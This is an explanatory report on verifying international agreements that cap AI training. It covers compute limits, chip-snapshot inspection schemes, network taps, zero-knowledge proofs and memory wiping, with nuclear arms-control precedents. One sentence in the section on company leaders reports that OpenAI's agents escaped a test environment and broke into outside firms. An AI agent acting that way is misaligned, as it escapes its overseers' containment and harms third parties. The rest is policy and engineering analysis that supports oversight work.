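# Working on the verification of international AI agreements

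## Why an AI agreement would need verification, and how few people work on it

Verification is checking, by technical or human means, that a party to an agreement is following its rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification is a standard part of nuclear arms control, where inspectors visit missile plants and seismometers detect underground explosions. For AI, it is mostly a plan, and most of the tools it would need are unfinished. A small number of specialists advise others, especially engineers, to help build these tools before any government needs them. They assume that an agreement on advanced AI would not hold without verification and that hardly anyone is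 building the tools for it.

### One rule, two rivals

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will train an AI model above a set size. Training makes or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model, called inference, stays legal. The negotiators would probably measure size by compute, the computing power used in the training run, and count it in chips, hours of chip time or FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A, the prover, has to show that it complies, and B, the verifier, checks. Because the rule binds both states, each has both roles.

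Compute is the natural thing to count because it is hard to hide or duplicate. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this case in the Center for Humane Technology's August 2026 podcast conversation, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. She argues that anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, while chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain.

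If both states hold back, both gain time to make their systems safer. If A holds back and B does not, B pulls ahead, perhaps for good. A month after signing, A cannot see into B's data centres, and B can easily promise to hold back without doing so. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a commentary from September 2026 that also takes a cap on training compute as its example, concludes that without a way to verify compliance, each signatory has reason to assume the worst of the others and to cheat in turn. Companies face the same problem among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would prefer that neither did.

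A will refuse the obvious remedy, which is to open its data centres to B's engineers, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The code also contains methods that A's companies spent years developing, and the machines hold the data of customers who never agreed to a foreign inspection. This problem is older than AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access that reassures a rival can also show that rival weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. A therefore needs a way to prove that no run went over the limit while revealing as little else as possible. Yonadav Shavit's scheme for detecting large training runs is meant to do this, as are later proposals to tap a data centre's network cables and to rerun samples of its declared work.

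How good the check has to be depends on who might cheat. Much of the planning can assume a covert adversary, meaning a prover that would cheat only if it expected to keep looking compliant. If A is such a prover, B can accept some chance of missing a violation, as long as detection is likely enough to deter A and would come early enough for B to respond.

It also matters who does the checking. Egan recalls that after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in 2020, China held up Australian exports on technical grounds, including live lobsters that supposedly contained traces of metals. Australia tested the lobsters and announced that nothing was wrong with them, but this changed nobody's mind. Egan concludes that a check persuades outsiders only when independent experts stand behind it. The Lowy Institute piece recommends Australia for the job, arguing that a country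 with no frontier laboratories has none to favour and would gain little from stolen secrets. It concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

### What carries over from nuclear arms control

The most encouraging precedent is a machine called CargoScan. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and the Americans had to know that a Soviet plant still allowed to make other missiles was not shipping banned ones. Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, describes the machine in the Center for Humane Technology conversation. An X-ray scanner at the factory measured the diameter of missiles inside outgoing rail cars. The diameter was enough to tell a banned missile from a permitted one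 without revealing the rest of the design, which the Soviets wanted to keep secret. (Fist credits both countries with developing the scanner, but the United States built it.) A and B want the same kind of measurement, one that shows whether the other side is complying and reveals almost nothing else.

Fist also calls CargoScan the key to the treaty. That is probably an overstatement, since the scanner began operating at the plant only after the two governments had signed.

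An earlier negotiation went worse. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not seismologists' estimates. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checking.

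An AI agreement would raise the same question with larger numbers. Fist puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million and estimates that inspectors would need to make around 10,000 visits a year to be 90% confident that the chips are where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, makes about 3,000 a year. A and B would still have to decide whether 90% confidence is enough.

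The nuclear comparison fails in several ways, and the most serious is strategic. Some of the treaties between the superpowers rested on parity, since each side could destroy the other and neither expected to escape that threat. Daley points out that a state ahead in AI may expect its lead to become a lasting monopoly, and would then have little reason to accept even discreet monitoring. Even a much weaker agreement, in which both states could train whatever they liked but had to declare their largest training runs in advance, would reduce the leader's advantage. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only while neither side can count on a small lead lasting.

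AI chips are also harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can tell some missiles apart by their diameter, but the same chip can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Egan says that early research has begun to tell training from inference by signals such as a chip's energy use and activity. Those signals are much harder to interpret than a missile's diameter. Private companies also own most of what an inspector would want to see, and they have trade secrets to protect and shareholders to answer to.

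One failure of nuclear verification is also relevant to AI agreements. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA had been inspecting the sites that Iraq declared. For A and B, a declared data centre is one whose existence and chips the prover has reported to the verifier. Even perfect instruments in every declared data centre would miss a training run somewhere else. Egan is somewhat encouraged that the IAEA later obtained broader powers and that enforcement improved.

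### What exists at the end of 2026

Calls for the ability to slow AI development have multiplied. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signers were not asking for an immediate slowdown. They want the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of the most advanced automated AI development. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

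The heads of AI companies have also become more open to slowing AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios, after the company's own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside firms. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in a post calling for slower gains in capability, with outside evaluators inside the companies (McKay, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*).

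Governments have agreed on much less. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced regular talks on AI risks and a communication channel for incidents. In Shenzhen in November, Xi and Donald Trump agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Within the United States, the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*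 (2026).

As reported, none of these arrangements caps the size of a training run or lets one state's inspectors into another's data centres, and the public record shows no other agreement that does either. This suggests that no international agreement in force at the end of 2026 limits frontier training, and that A and B remain hypothetical.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses three ways of checking, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper isn't binding on anyone, but it is interesting partly because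 of who wrote it. At a workshop in Berkeley that spring, participants had judged that mainland China had essentially no community working on treaty verification of AI.

### Is the work neglected?

The figure readers are most likely to encounter comes from Fist, who said in the Center for Humane Technology conversation that "definitely less than 50" people work on the engineering side. This is not a rigorous count. Fist bases it on having probably met basically everyone who works on the problem, so it misses anyone outside that circle, such as engineers in classified programmes. Fist also wants the field to expand massively, which could favour a low estimate. Still, someone who has spent years in so small a field is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also refers to "a small group of engineers".

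The Future of Life Institute initiated the two-day Berkeley workshop, which brought together about 40 people. They came from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits, so some of them do no engineering. Many are presumably also among Fist's 50, so adding the two numbers would count those people twice.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole field of AI safety at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Fifty people would be under 5% of that total, which is also a rough estimate. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the author calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter noticed that the author's revisions of past years always went upwards, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher. The author attributed part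 of the change to a different way of modelling growth. If the commenter is right, the engineers' share falls to 2 or 3%.

The engineering is more neglected than the policy work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists authors from more than twenty institutions, which suggests that a fair number of people think about such agreements at least some of the time. The engineering skills are not rare. Fist says that many thousands of people already test whether chips resist tampering and whether an attacker can extract their secret keys, but almost none of them do it to help verify AI agreements.

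Interest has grown since August. IFP now recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and the paper by Shih and colleagues appeared in November. But nobody seems to have published a new headcount, so we don't know how many engineers have joined since the summer.

### The objection from political will

The main shortage may be of political will rather than of people working on verification. Better verification tools will not stop a government that wants to race, and there is plenty of evidence that governments want to race. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that only pressure through export controls will change its calculation. Trump told the November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle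 AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Daley, who takes verification seriously, agrees that it "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

People who work on verification mostly answer that the tools take a long time to develop. Negotiators can rely only on tools that exist, or that they can be sure of getting. Fist reckons that a chip maker has to finalize a design a year before production starts, and that the new chips need at least another year to make up most of the world's compute. The whole process would take at least two years from a finished design, which doesn't exist yet. Fist says many people at the frontier laboratories expect AI systems that can build their own successors within 18 months. If the will to agree appeared suddenly, after a disaster for instance, A and B would have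 to manage with whatever tools already existed.

Another reply is that verification would make a pause less expensive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who claims no expertise, observes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. This seems the better of the two arguments, because it assumes only that leaders care how much they would lose under an agreement, not that verification tools can create political will. They would lose far less from a pause that spares the rest of the AI industry than from one that closes it.

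The history of the test ban supports both camps. Egan says that a physicist at the RAND research institute and others doubted that explosions could be told apart from earthquakes, and that these doubts slowed the push for a ban for quite a while. Scientists built the monitoring network anyway, and it has detected all six North Korean tests. Yet the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the network serves, has never entered into force. CargoScan supports the sceptics' opponents better, but only up to a point. The scanner arrived after the signing, and the negotiators could count on it because X-raying a metal object was already routine, which checking a training run is not yet.

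The Berkeley participants reached no clear consensus on how far even tested, deployment-ready verification tools would change what leaders decide. Some argued that fear of a rival's secret progress is the most common excuse of people who consider the AI race reckless but take part anyway, and that verification would remove that excuse. Others replied that governments currently judge the rewards of AI to be worth the risks, and that the mere possibility of verification would not change that judgment.

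## Finding the chips and detecting a forbidden training run

To enforce a cap on the size of training runs, state B has to know where state A's chips are and what A has been doing with them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for B to learn both without seeing A's models or data. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in 2022.) The scheme treats A as a covert adversary that may have government hackers. It is only a design, and Shavit acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build some parts of it.

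### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

The weights of a large model don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them among many chips, and each chip holds an up-to-date piece throughout the run. Shavit wants the chip's firmware, the chip maker's low-level software, to pause the chip at random moments and copy this piece to A's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the piece, a short fingerprint that identifies the weights without revealing them. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that B trusts. The snapshots have to be random so that A can't prepare for them, and they should be rare because the other chips in the run may have to wait while one chip takes its snapshot. Shavit's calculations use one snapshot per chip every ten days on average.

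B can't learn anything about the run from a hash alone. Training is nearly deterministic, so the same data in the same order, with the same settings, lead to almost the same weights, and Shavit thinks it would be very hard to reach those weights any other way. For every run, A therefore has to keep a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of the full weights saved at intervals. When B finds a hash on a chip, A has to supply a transcript that leads to it.

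Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so B tests samples of the transcript. It picks two saved copies of the weights, repeats the training steps between them starting from the earlier copy, and compares the result with the later copy. The two should be very close but not identical, because tiny hardware differences make even honest repetitions diverge slightly.

The checks run on a small cluster of chips that both states trust and that has no connection to the outside world. At first, A gives B only hashes of the transcript. Later, A loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes. The cluster then reruns the chosen stretches and reports a pass or a fail. It can also check whether the transcript complies with the rule, for instance by adding up the compute.

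Inspectors still have to examine the chips physically. Security engineers generally assume that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find. B therefore picks chips at random from a list of all the chips A owns. For each one, an inspector checks the serial number against the list, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A can let the inspectors into its buildings or send the servers to a neutral site.

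### How many chips B has to inspect

B needs to catch only one chip from a forbidden run, so it can leave most chips alone. Shavit's formula for the number of inspections is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

The example values below are for "Chinchilla-280B", a projected model with 280 billion weights, and for a prover that owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

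| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | about 62 |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| C | Chips that the prover owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| Tm | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

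Dividing H by a gives 1.15 × 10^5 H100-days of work. To finish in 30 days, the prover needs at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of its stock, so a chip that B picks at random has a 3.8% chance of having taken part. That chip may not have saved a snapshot, but at a rate of one every ten days, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A single inspection therefore has about a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, and the chance that s inspections all miss is (1 − 0.036)^s. This falls to 10% at about 62 chips a month, or roughly 760 a year, which is less than 1% of the stock. (The paper's table gives 771 because it replaces log(1 − x) with −x, a common approximation for small x.) The last factor, Tm/T, is 1 here. For a run that lasts several monitoring periods, it spreads the inspections over all of them.

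The 90% applies only to runs of at least 2H. A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run had passed H, so the run must continue beyond H for B to have time to catch one. B can close this gap by setting H at half the legal limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections. Shavit also found that if A used fewer chips for longer, the chance of detection would fall by less than 5%, because each chip would go through more rounds of sampling.

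The size of the run matters far more. For the same 100,000 chips, the paper's table lists 24,300 inspections a year for a run like that of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, but only 60 for a projected run 13 times the size of Chinchilla-280B.

Shavit also estimates the number of inspections needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take some 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

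Fist and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, both estimate that the world already has about twice as many chips as Shavit imagined. But the formula depends on total computing power, a times C, and Shavit's chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. For 20 million, the formula gives about 155 inspectors. However, the stock roughly tripled in 2025, so it has probably passed 30 million since.

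A cap near the current frontier would require far fewer inspections. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With a cap at that level, even 30 million H100-equivalents would require only about 4,600 inspections a year, which five inspectors could manage. The number would rise if better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute and the negotiators lowered the cap to match. Still, a shortage of inspectors is unlikely to stop the scheme.

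### Keeping a complete list of chips

The formula assumes that B draws from a complete list. Shavit would build this list starting at the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. An international group would watch the production lines, follow the chips through packaging and record each chip's number and owner in a directory. If chips went missing on the way, the last holder would have to account for them. The random inspections also test the directory, because an owner who has secretly sold a chip can't show it to the inspectors.

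Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so these five companies could supply most of the directory. Public data are much too rough to replace their records, since most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span about a factor of two.

The experience with American export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. At full speed, that many chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine days, though in practice many different buyers hold them and nobody trains at full speed. The smuggling shows that a small share of the world's chips can be enough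 to break an agreement. There was no directory of the kind that Shavit proposes, so we can't conclude that one would fail.

### Data centres that nobody declared

If chips go missing, B has to look for the building that houses them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods and sorts them by the cooperation they require. National technical means, a term from arms control, need no consent from the state under suspicion. Access-dependent methods need that state's permission, and hardware-dependent methods need an agreement on how manufacturers build chips.

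| Group | Method | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Large sites, from their cooling equipment and heat |
| | Whistleblowers | Hidden sites or forbidden runs that an insider knows about |
| | Energy monitoring | Large sites, and perhaps unusual activity at known ones |
| | Customs data | Imports beyond what declared sites need |
| | Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware |
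| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Excess chips at declared sites; forbidden runs, if the chips keep logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a plant can make, and whether they have the agreed features |
| | Developer inspections | Unauthorised code or training |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Chips outside their declared location |
| | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, such as connecting too many chips together |

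The search for undeclared data centres relies mainly on national technical means. Satellites and power data can point to a particular place, while customs and financial records can only suggest that an undeclared data centre exists. Factory inspections help B work out how many chips should exist. Location tracking could find the chips themselves, but it needs further hardware research and would cover only new chips. Ordinary data centre inspections cover only declared sites, but the treaty could also allow short-notice inspections of suspected sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

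Most of the national technical means are already used for other purposes. The IAEA, for example, uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its visits. Energy monitoring is the least proven. Wasil and colleagues think it should be possible to estimate a site's FLOP from its power use, but they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

The size of the data centre needed for a forbidden training run depends on the cap. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, a site that could repeat Grok 4's run in a month would need around 300 megawatts, and one that could train Chinchilla-280B in a month would need about 6 megawatts. The true figures would be higher because real chips run below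 their peak speed. Satellites and grid data have a good chance of revealing the 300-megawatt site, but many kinds of industrial building could use 6 megawatts. Monitoring from outside is therefore much more useful for a cap near the frontier than for a strict one.

Public knowledge of China's computing power is still patchy. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because the infrastructure is opaque, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question in its title unanswered. Governments with spy satellites presumably know more. Researchers can also study individual sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a November 2026 report that estimates the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest data centre.

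### Old chips and ordinary work

Shavit warned in 2023 that the industry had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features that the scheme needs. Some might be impossible to retrofit or even to find. The stock is now in the tens of millions. B's problem is how much the unmonitored chips can do, and one per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 could repeat Grok 4's training run in a month at full speed. The chips in use today will make up only a third of the world's computing power in a year's time if the total keeps tripling every year, but they will still be able to do as much. This is a good reason to work on equipment that inspectors can add to existing data centres, such as network taps.

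Training is also hard to tell from other uses of the same chips, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise a training run. Until someone finds one, A would have to exempt some of its chips from taking snapshots, and B's assurance would cover only the chips that A agreed to monitor. Even a modest exemption could leave room for a forbidden run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, for research and for serving about a billion users, and that one million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

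### Checking a transcript without reading it

The test of the transcript is the least finished part of Shavit's design. It builds on "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's problem is harder, because A knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more compute to fake a transcript than it used for the run itself. B has some advantages, since A must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests B will use, and B can keep some of them secret. But Shavit leaves a provably secure and efficient test to future work.

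Overhead matters too. Shavit remarks that developers would accept 1% much more easily than 20%. The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) fingerprints the weights and data at every update, links the records in a signed chain and replays randomly chosen updates. It made training up to 19% slower on a model with 2 billion weights. Liu and Sharma designed it to help scientists check one another's papers, and their fast version assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate a disguised program on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for academics but is hard to justify for a state.

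Other researchers hope to replace the trusted cluster with zero-knowledge proofs. These are computer-generated proofs that convince B that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Shavit judged them too inefficient for large training runs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness and builds each step on the last. One system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small image-recognition network, and a large run can have millions of steps.

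Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that A need not prove every step. In their design, A publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and model description before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. Taps on the network cables provide an independent record. B then challenges random steps, and A repeats each one on ordinary chips and proves only that the results fit the hashes. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, not counting the proofs. Previous estimates for zero-knowledge proofs of training were around 500,000 times the cost of the run.

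These figures are mostly projections. The largest item, the overhead of making training exactly repeatable, comes from tests with a much smaller model on eight chips. The design has thirteen open problems, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, twice the 18 months that Fist mentioned for AI systems that can build their own successors.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that doesn't use the training history. A commits to the finished weights, B then chooses test texts, and A proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations that the prototype covers took 131 seconds to prove, and B could check the proof in under half a second. The method would suit a rule that limits what a model can do. It can't enforce a cap on compute, because the proof doesn't show how A trained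 the model. It also can't show that A has no other models.

### Many sites, reinforcement learning and inference

Shavit's sampling still works when a run is spread over several data centres, as long as B monitors the chips at every site, because B samples chips rather than buildings. If several companies contribute chips, B has to treat them as one large owner, which raises the number of inspections. Spreading a run out does more to weaken the methods that look for undeclared sites, because several small buildings are harder to notice than one large one. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover runs spread over several sites. For now, developers still seem to want very large sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

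Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, is a bigger problem. One of Shavit's safeguards has A commit to its training data before the run begins, so that it can't later invent data to fit a snapshot. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during the run, so A can't commit to that data in advance. Shavit saw this problem in 2023, and it has become more important since. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that frontier capabilities increasingly depend on reinforcement learning, but their own design leaves it for later.

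It also blurs the line between training and inference, because a model has to run to make its attempts. Inference is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of forbidden inference to future research. Shavit's scheme can't prevent it either, since A can copy a finished model without leaving a trace and run it on consumer chips. B therefore has good reason to catch a forbidden run before it ends. B can use the sampling formula for this by setting H at a fraction of the cap and inspecting chips continuously, but that requires more inspections.

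## Checking what a declared data centre is doing

Suppose B has a complete list of A's chips and knows that nearly all of them are in declared data centres. B still has to find out what the chips are doing. Besides the cap on training, the two states might also agree to run only models that have passed certain safety tests. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a way to check both kinds of rule with equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The 2026 paper is a working draft, published partly so that security experts and engineers would point out its mistakes, and nobody has built the whole system.

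### One answer, from request to verdict

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every wire that carries information between an AI cluster and the outside world. Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot in A's data centre. The question reaches a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips over an optical cable, and the model's answer leaves over the same cable. B's tap on that cable computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each batch of data that passes through, and sends only the hashes out of the building. The cable also carries other users' requests, file transfers and engineers' maintenance sessions, and the tap hashes all of this traffic without sorting it.

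A keeps the original data and declares its work in a manifest, a log of what each stretch of traffic was, for example the answer to a particular request. B already holds hashes of the data, so A cannot later change the data to fit a false manifest.

The audit can take place at any time while A still has the data:

1. B picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed facility inside A's data centre, over a link that carries data in one direction only.
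2. A supplies the data behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. The facility holds at least three small clusters of computers. A trusts one, B trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and runs the model again on the user's question.
4. Each cluster compares the new answer with the recorded one. It then checks the work against the rules, for instance whether the model is on the approved list.
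5. The clusters compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the facility only if they agree, and it normally contains little more than the hashes that B asked about.

The question, the answer and the weights never leave A's building, even in encrypted form. If A can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If re-running the computation gives a different answer, A may have made a false declaration or something may have broken. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the facility and the two states investigate.

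Random sampling keeps the audit small. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks without a failure would give B 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the recorded work broke the rules, whatever the size of the data centre. But at a site with 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is as much as 200 chips can do, so B might want more checks at the largest sites.

### Why neither state has to trust the other's chips

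B's taps read A's traffic, and B's cluster in the sealed facility handles A's weights. A would never allow this if it had to rely on B's word about what these devices do. Even taking them apart wouldn't show for certain what they do. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

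In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own chips, and both states inspect the much simpler parts that control what passes between them. One such part is an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that the light continues into both. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives A a copy of every bit that B receives, so A can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

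The light could still carry a hidden message in its timing or wavelength. A therefore adds a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, sent at times A chooses. A's relay could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to B's device for comparison.

Processors simple enough for B to trust are too slow to run a large model. B's trusted processor can give the job to a fast AI chip that B doesn't trust, as long as it sends the chip only the question and not the answer that A recorded. Without that answer to copy, the chip can match it only by doing the computation.

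Keeping A's secrets from B is an unsolved problem. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the sealed facility could matter, and each deliberate fault in B's equipment could reveal one bit. The states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. They would also have to choose between building a facility in every data centre, which means more places to guard, and sharing a few facilities, which means sending A's data out of its buildings.

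Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the sealed facility unnecessary. They are slow to produce, but B needs them for only a sample of requests. With existing software, one Nvidia A100 chip takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests at a 200,000-chip site broke the rules. But the software doesn't yet reproduce the rounding errors of real AI chips, so its results differ slightly from the originals.

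### When a repeated run gives a different answer

Rounding also complicates ordinary re-execution. A chip rounds as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally this changes a word in the answer. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how A has split the model among its chips, and how many requests the chips process together (the batch size). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment.

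B could tolerate small differences. A statistical method called DiFR estimates whether the declared model is likely to have produced the recorded answer. But the more difference B tolerates, the more information A can hide in its traffic. Cankaya would rather have A record the batch size and the other settings, so that the sealed facility can repeat the arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The software isn't yet optimised for speed.

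Exact arithmetic would reduce the number of false alarms, but B would still have to tell a fault from a violation. A mismatch could come from cheating, a bug in the auditing software or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. The checks won't deter A if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one innocent failure in a million would cause an alarm every day.

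Cankaya recommends extensive testing to learn which faults are normal, and a procedure, agreed in advance, under which A discloses more and more after an alarm until the cause is clear. The draft doesn't specify the procedure, because that is partly a political question. Better engineering can make alarms rarer, but negotiators will have to decide what A must show B when one occurs.

### Work that never crosses a tap

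B's taps record only what passes through the cables, but information can also leave a building as radio signals, as sound or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that filters, enclosures and jamming could keep these leaks below kilobits per second but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out the weights of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 300 years, but the same channel could carry a few million words of text a day. So the limit would do much more to stop A from removing a secretly trained model than to stop A from using it there. The protection also has to be cheap enough for whole data centres, and manufacturers still assemble the best power-line filters mostly by hand.

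Memory wiping can help show that A's machines don't hold undeclared models or data. B sends a starting number, and A's machines use it to calculate enough data to fill all their memory. B then asks for the contents of random locations and sets a deadline too short for the machines to calculate the data again. If the replies are correct and on time, the memory had almost no room for anything else. A has to wipe everything at once, because otherwise it could move data from one device to another.

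The hardware engineering firm Amodo has tried this on a small scale. Its *Memory Wipes* reports erasing an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Amodo also measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could do the calculations. From these measurements, it estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, excluding the disks.

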